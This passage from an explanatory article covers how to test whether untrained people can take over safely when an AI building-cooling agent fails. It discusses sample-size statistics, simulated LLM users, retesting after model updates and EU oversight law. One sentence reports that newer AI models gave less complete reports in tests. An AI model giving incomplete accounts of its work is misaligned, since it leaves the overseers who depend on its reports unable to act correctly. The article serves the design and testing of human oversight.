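An engineer has to confirm that the rattling pump will be harmless for the next hour. Otherwise, people would learn from the second case to ignore real danger.

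One test varies the agent's report while the plant behaves identically for every participant. Some participants get an accurate report, some are falsely told that the agent will soon resume, and some get no report. If those given the false report fail more often, the panel depends too much on the agent.

As a baseline, randomly selected participants use the building's old panel, with its list of alarms and the agent's vague message. Without this group, a 90% success rate with the new panel could mean that the panel is excellent or that the task is easy. The testers score both groups from the plant's log, using rules that don't require knowing which panel a person had.

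Each participant should face only one failure, because a second takeover is easier than the first. The test therefore needs 179 people, not counting those who answer freeze questions: 59 on the new panel and 40 on the old one for the first case, and 20 for each of the other four cases. At an hour each, the 179 would occupy one test room for about four and a half weeks. A manufacturer that sells the panel to hundreds of buildings could justify this, though the manager of a single building hardly could.

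### How many people are enough?

Suppose a fraction *p* of all the people who might be on duty would succeed. The chance that *n* of them, chosen at random, all succeed is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

**p = 0.05^(1/n)**

If the true success rate were 86%, about one guard in seven would fail, but a group of 20 would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect score. Any lower success rate would make a perfect score less likely.

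A single failure lowers the bound considerably. The test must then allow for all the ways in which either nobody or exactly one person fails:

**pⁿ + n pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p) = 0.05**

| People tested | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 82% | 72% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

If one person fails, the testers need 93 people instead of 59 to show a 95% success rate, and 473 instead of 299 to show a 99% rate.

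The team has to fix the number of people and the pass mark before testing, and not add people after a disappointing result. Suppose 58 of 59 people succeed, and the team tests another 34, hoping to reach 92 out of 93. A panel with a true success rate of exactly 95% would then have a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it could pass at either stage. If the team changes the panel after a failure, it has to start again with new people.

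The arithmetic also holds only if the participants resemble the people who will be on duty. A perfect score from 299 engineering students is weak evidence that a tired guard would succeed. Testing 20 people on five failures each is also not equivalent to testing 100 people, since someone who misreads the panel once is likely to misread it again.

Showing that one panel is better than another takes fewer people than proving that a panel has a high success rate. If 53 of 59 people (90%) succeed with the new panel and 28 of 40 (70%) succeed with the old one, the improvement is probably between about 4 and 36 percentage points, so the new panel is almost certainly better. But the lower bound on the new panel's success rate is only 81%.

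Such tests can't rule out rare, deadly mistakes. If none of 59 people restarts a fan while someone's hand is in it, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. No practical number of participants could show that the risk is acceptably low, so the machine itself has to prevent the restart.

### Simulated users as a first screen

A language model can simulate the guard at almost no cost. The designer gives it a picture of the panel and a short description of a person, and asks what that person would think and press. A hundred runs in an afternoon could reveal that "paused" sounds temporary or that two buttons seem to do the same thing. The designer can fix such problems before using up any real participants. The formal checks for mode confusion complement these runs because they examine the machine's behaviour rather than its wording.

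Nuclear researchers also simulate how operators perform. For one such framework, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) collected data from students and professionals, as described in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*. Such a model needs measurements of real people before its predictions are of much use, and nobody has those measurements for guards facing a failed cooling agent.

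A language model is a poor substitute for the guard. Its training data included a lot of text about chillers. It processes every line on the screen, whereas a frightened person may see only the flashing one, and it doesn't have to find the plant room in the dark. If instructed to act confused, it produces an imitation that may not match how a confused person behaves. It may also make the same mistakes as the agent if both come from the same model family.

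Repeated runs of a simulated user are not a sample of independent people. If the model succeeds in 299 runs out of 299, the formula gives a lower bound of 99% on the success rate of that model with that prompt, but no bound for guards. A failure by a simulated user is a good reason to look at the panel again, but the test with people is still needed even if every simulated run succeeds.

### Retesting after an update

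An agent's supplier may replace its model several times a year, and few buildings can recruit another 179 strangers to repeat the test each time. Keeping the panel and the authority layer fixed reduces the retesting needed, because much of the earlier evidence still applies if the guard sees the same messages and presses the same buttons whichever model is running.

But an update can change the situation the guard takes over. Suppose the old agent gave up with 33 minutes left, while the new one keeps trying and gives up with 8 minutes left. The new agent may need help less often and still leave more guards too little time. An update can also make an agent's reports less complete, as OpenAI found in two tests of its newer models.

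The supplier should therefore run every update through a library of recorded and invented failures in simulation. For each failure, it looks at whether the time left at handover, the state of the equipment and the messages the guard would see stay within the range that people handled in the original test. If they all do, a small trial with perhaps 15 newcomers is a reasonable check. If the guard would get less time, a new message or a different set of actions to choose from, the supplier has to repeat the relevant part of the full test. Former participants can't take part again, because they already know the panel.

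### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes certain safety components. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's abilities and limits, override its output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to bring it to a halt in a safe state. An agent that only saves energy in an office building may fall outside this category, in which case Article 14 would not apply.

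In July 2026, the European Union postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes some safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Machinery now follows a separate route. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the change entered into force on 27 July 2026 and makes the Machinery Regulation the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Under the new wording, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including those on human oversight, and the added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

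According to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the rest of the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires most machines to have emergency stops that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The stop must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way.

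Neither law requires a test with untrained people. The AI Act requires testing against measures and thresholds that the provider defines in advance, but these need not include a takeover by someone unfamiliar with the system. It also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That is sensible for the building engineer, but it doesn't cover the guard. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks and foreseeable misuse, but they can do so without observing newcomers use the stop button.

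Older designs may be exempt from the new AI obligations for years. According to the July amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. For an agent that gets a new AI model every few months, the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.
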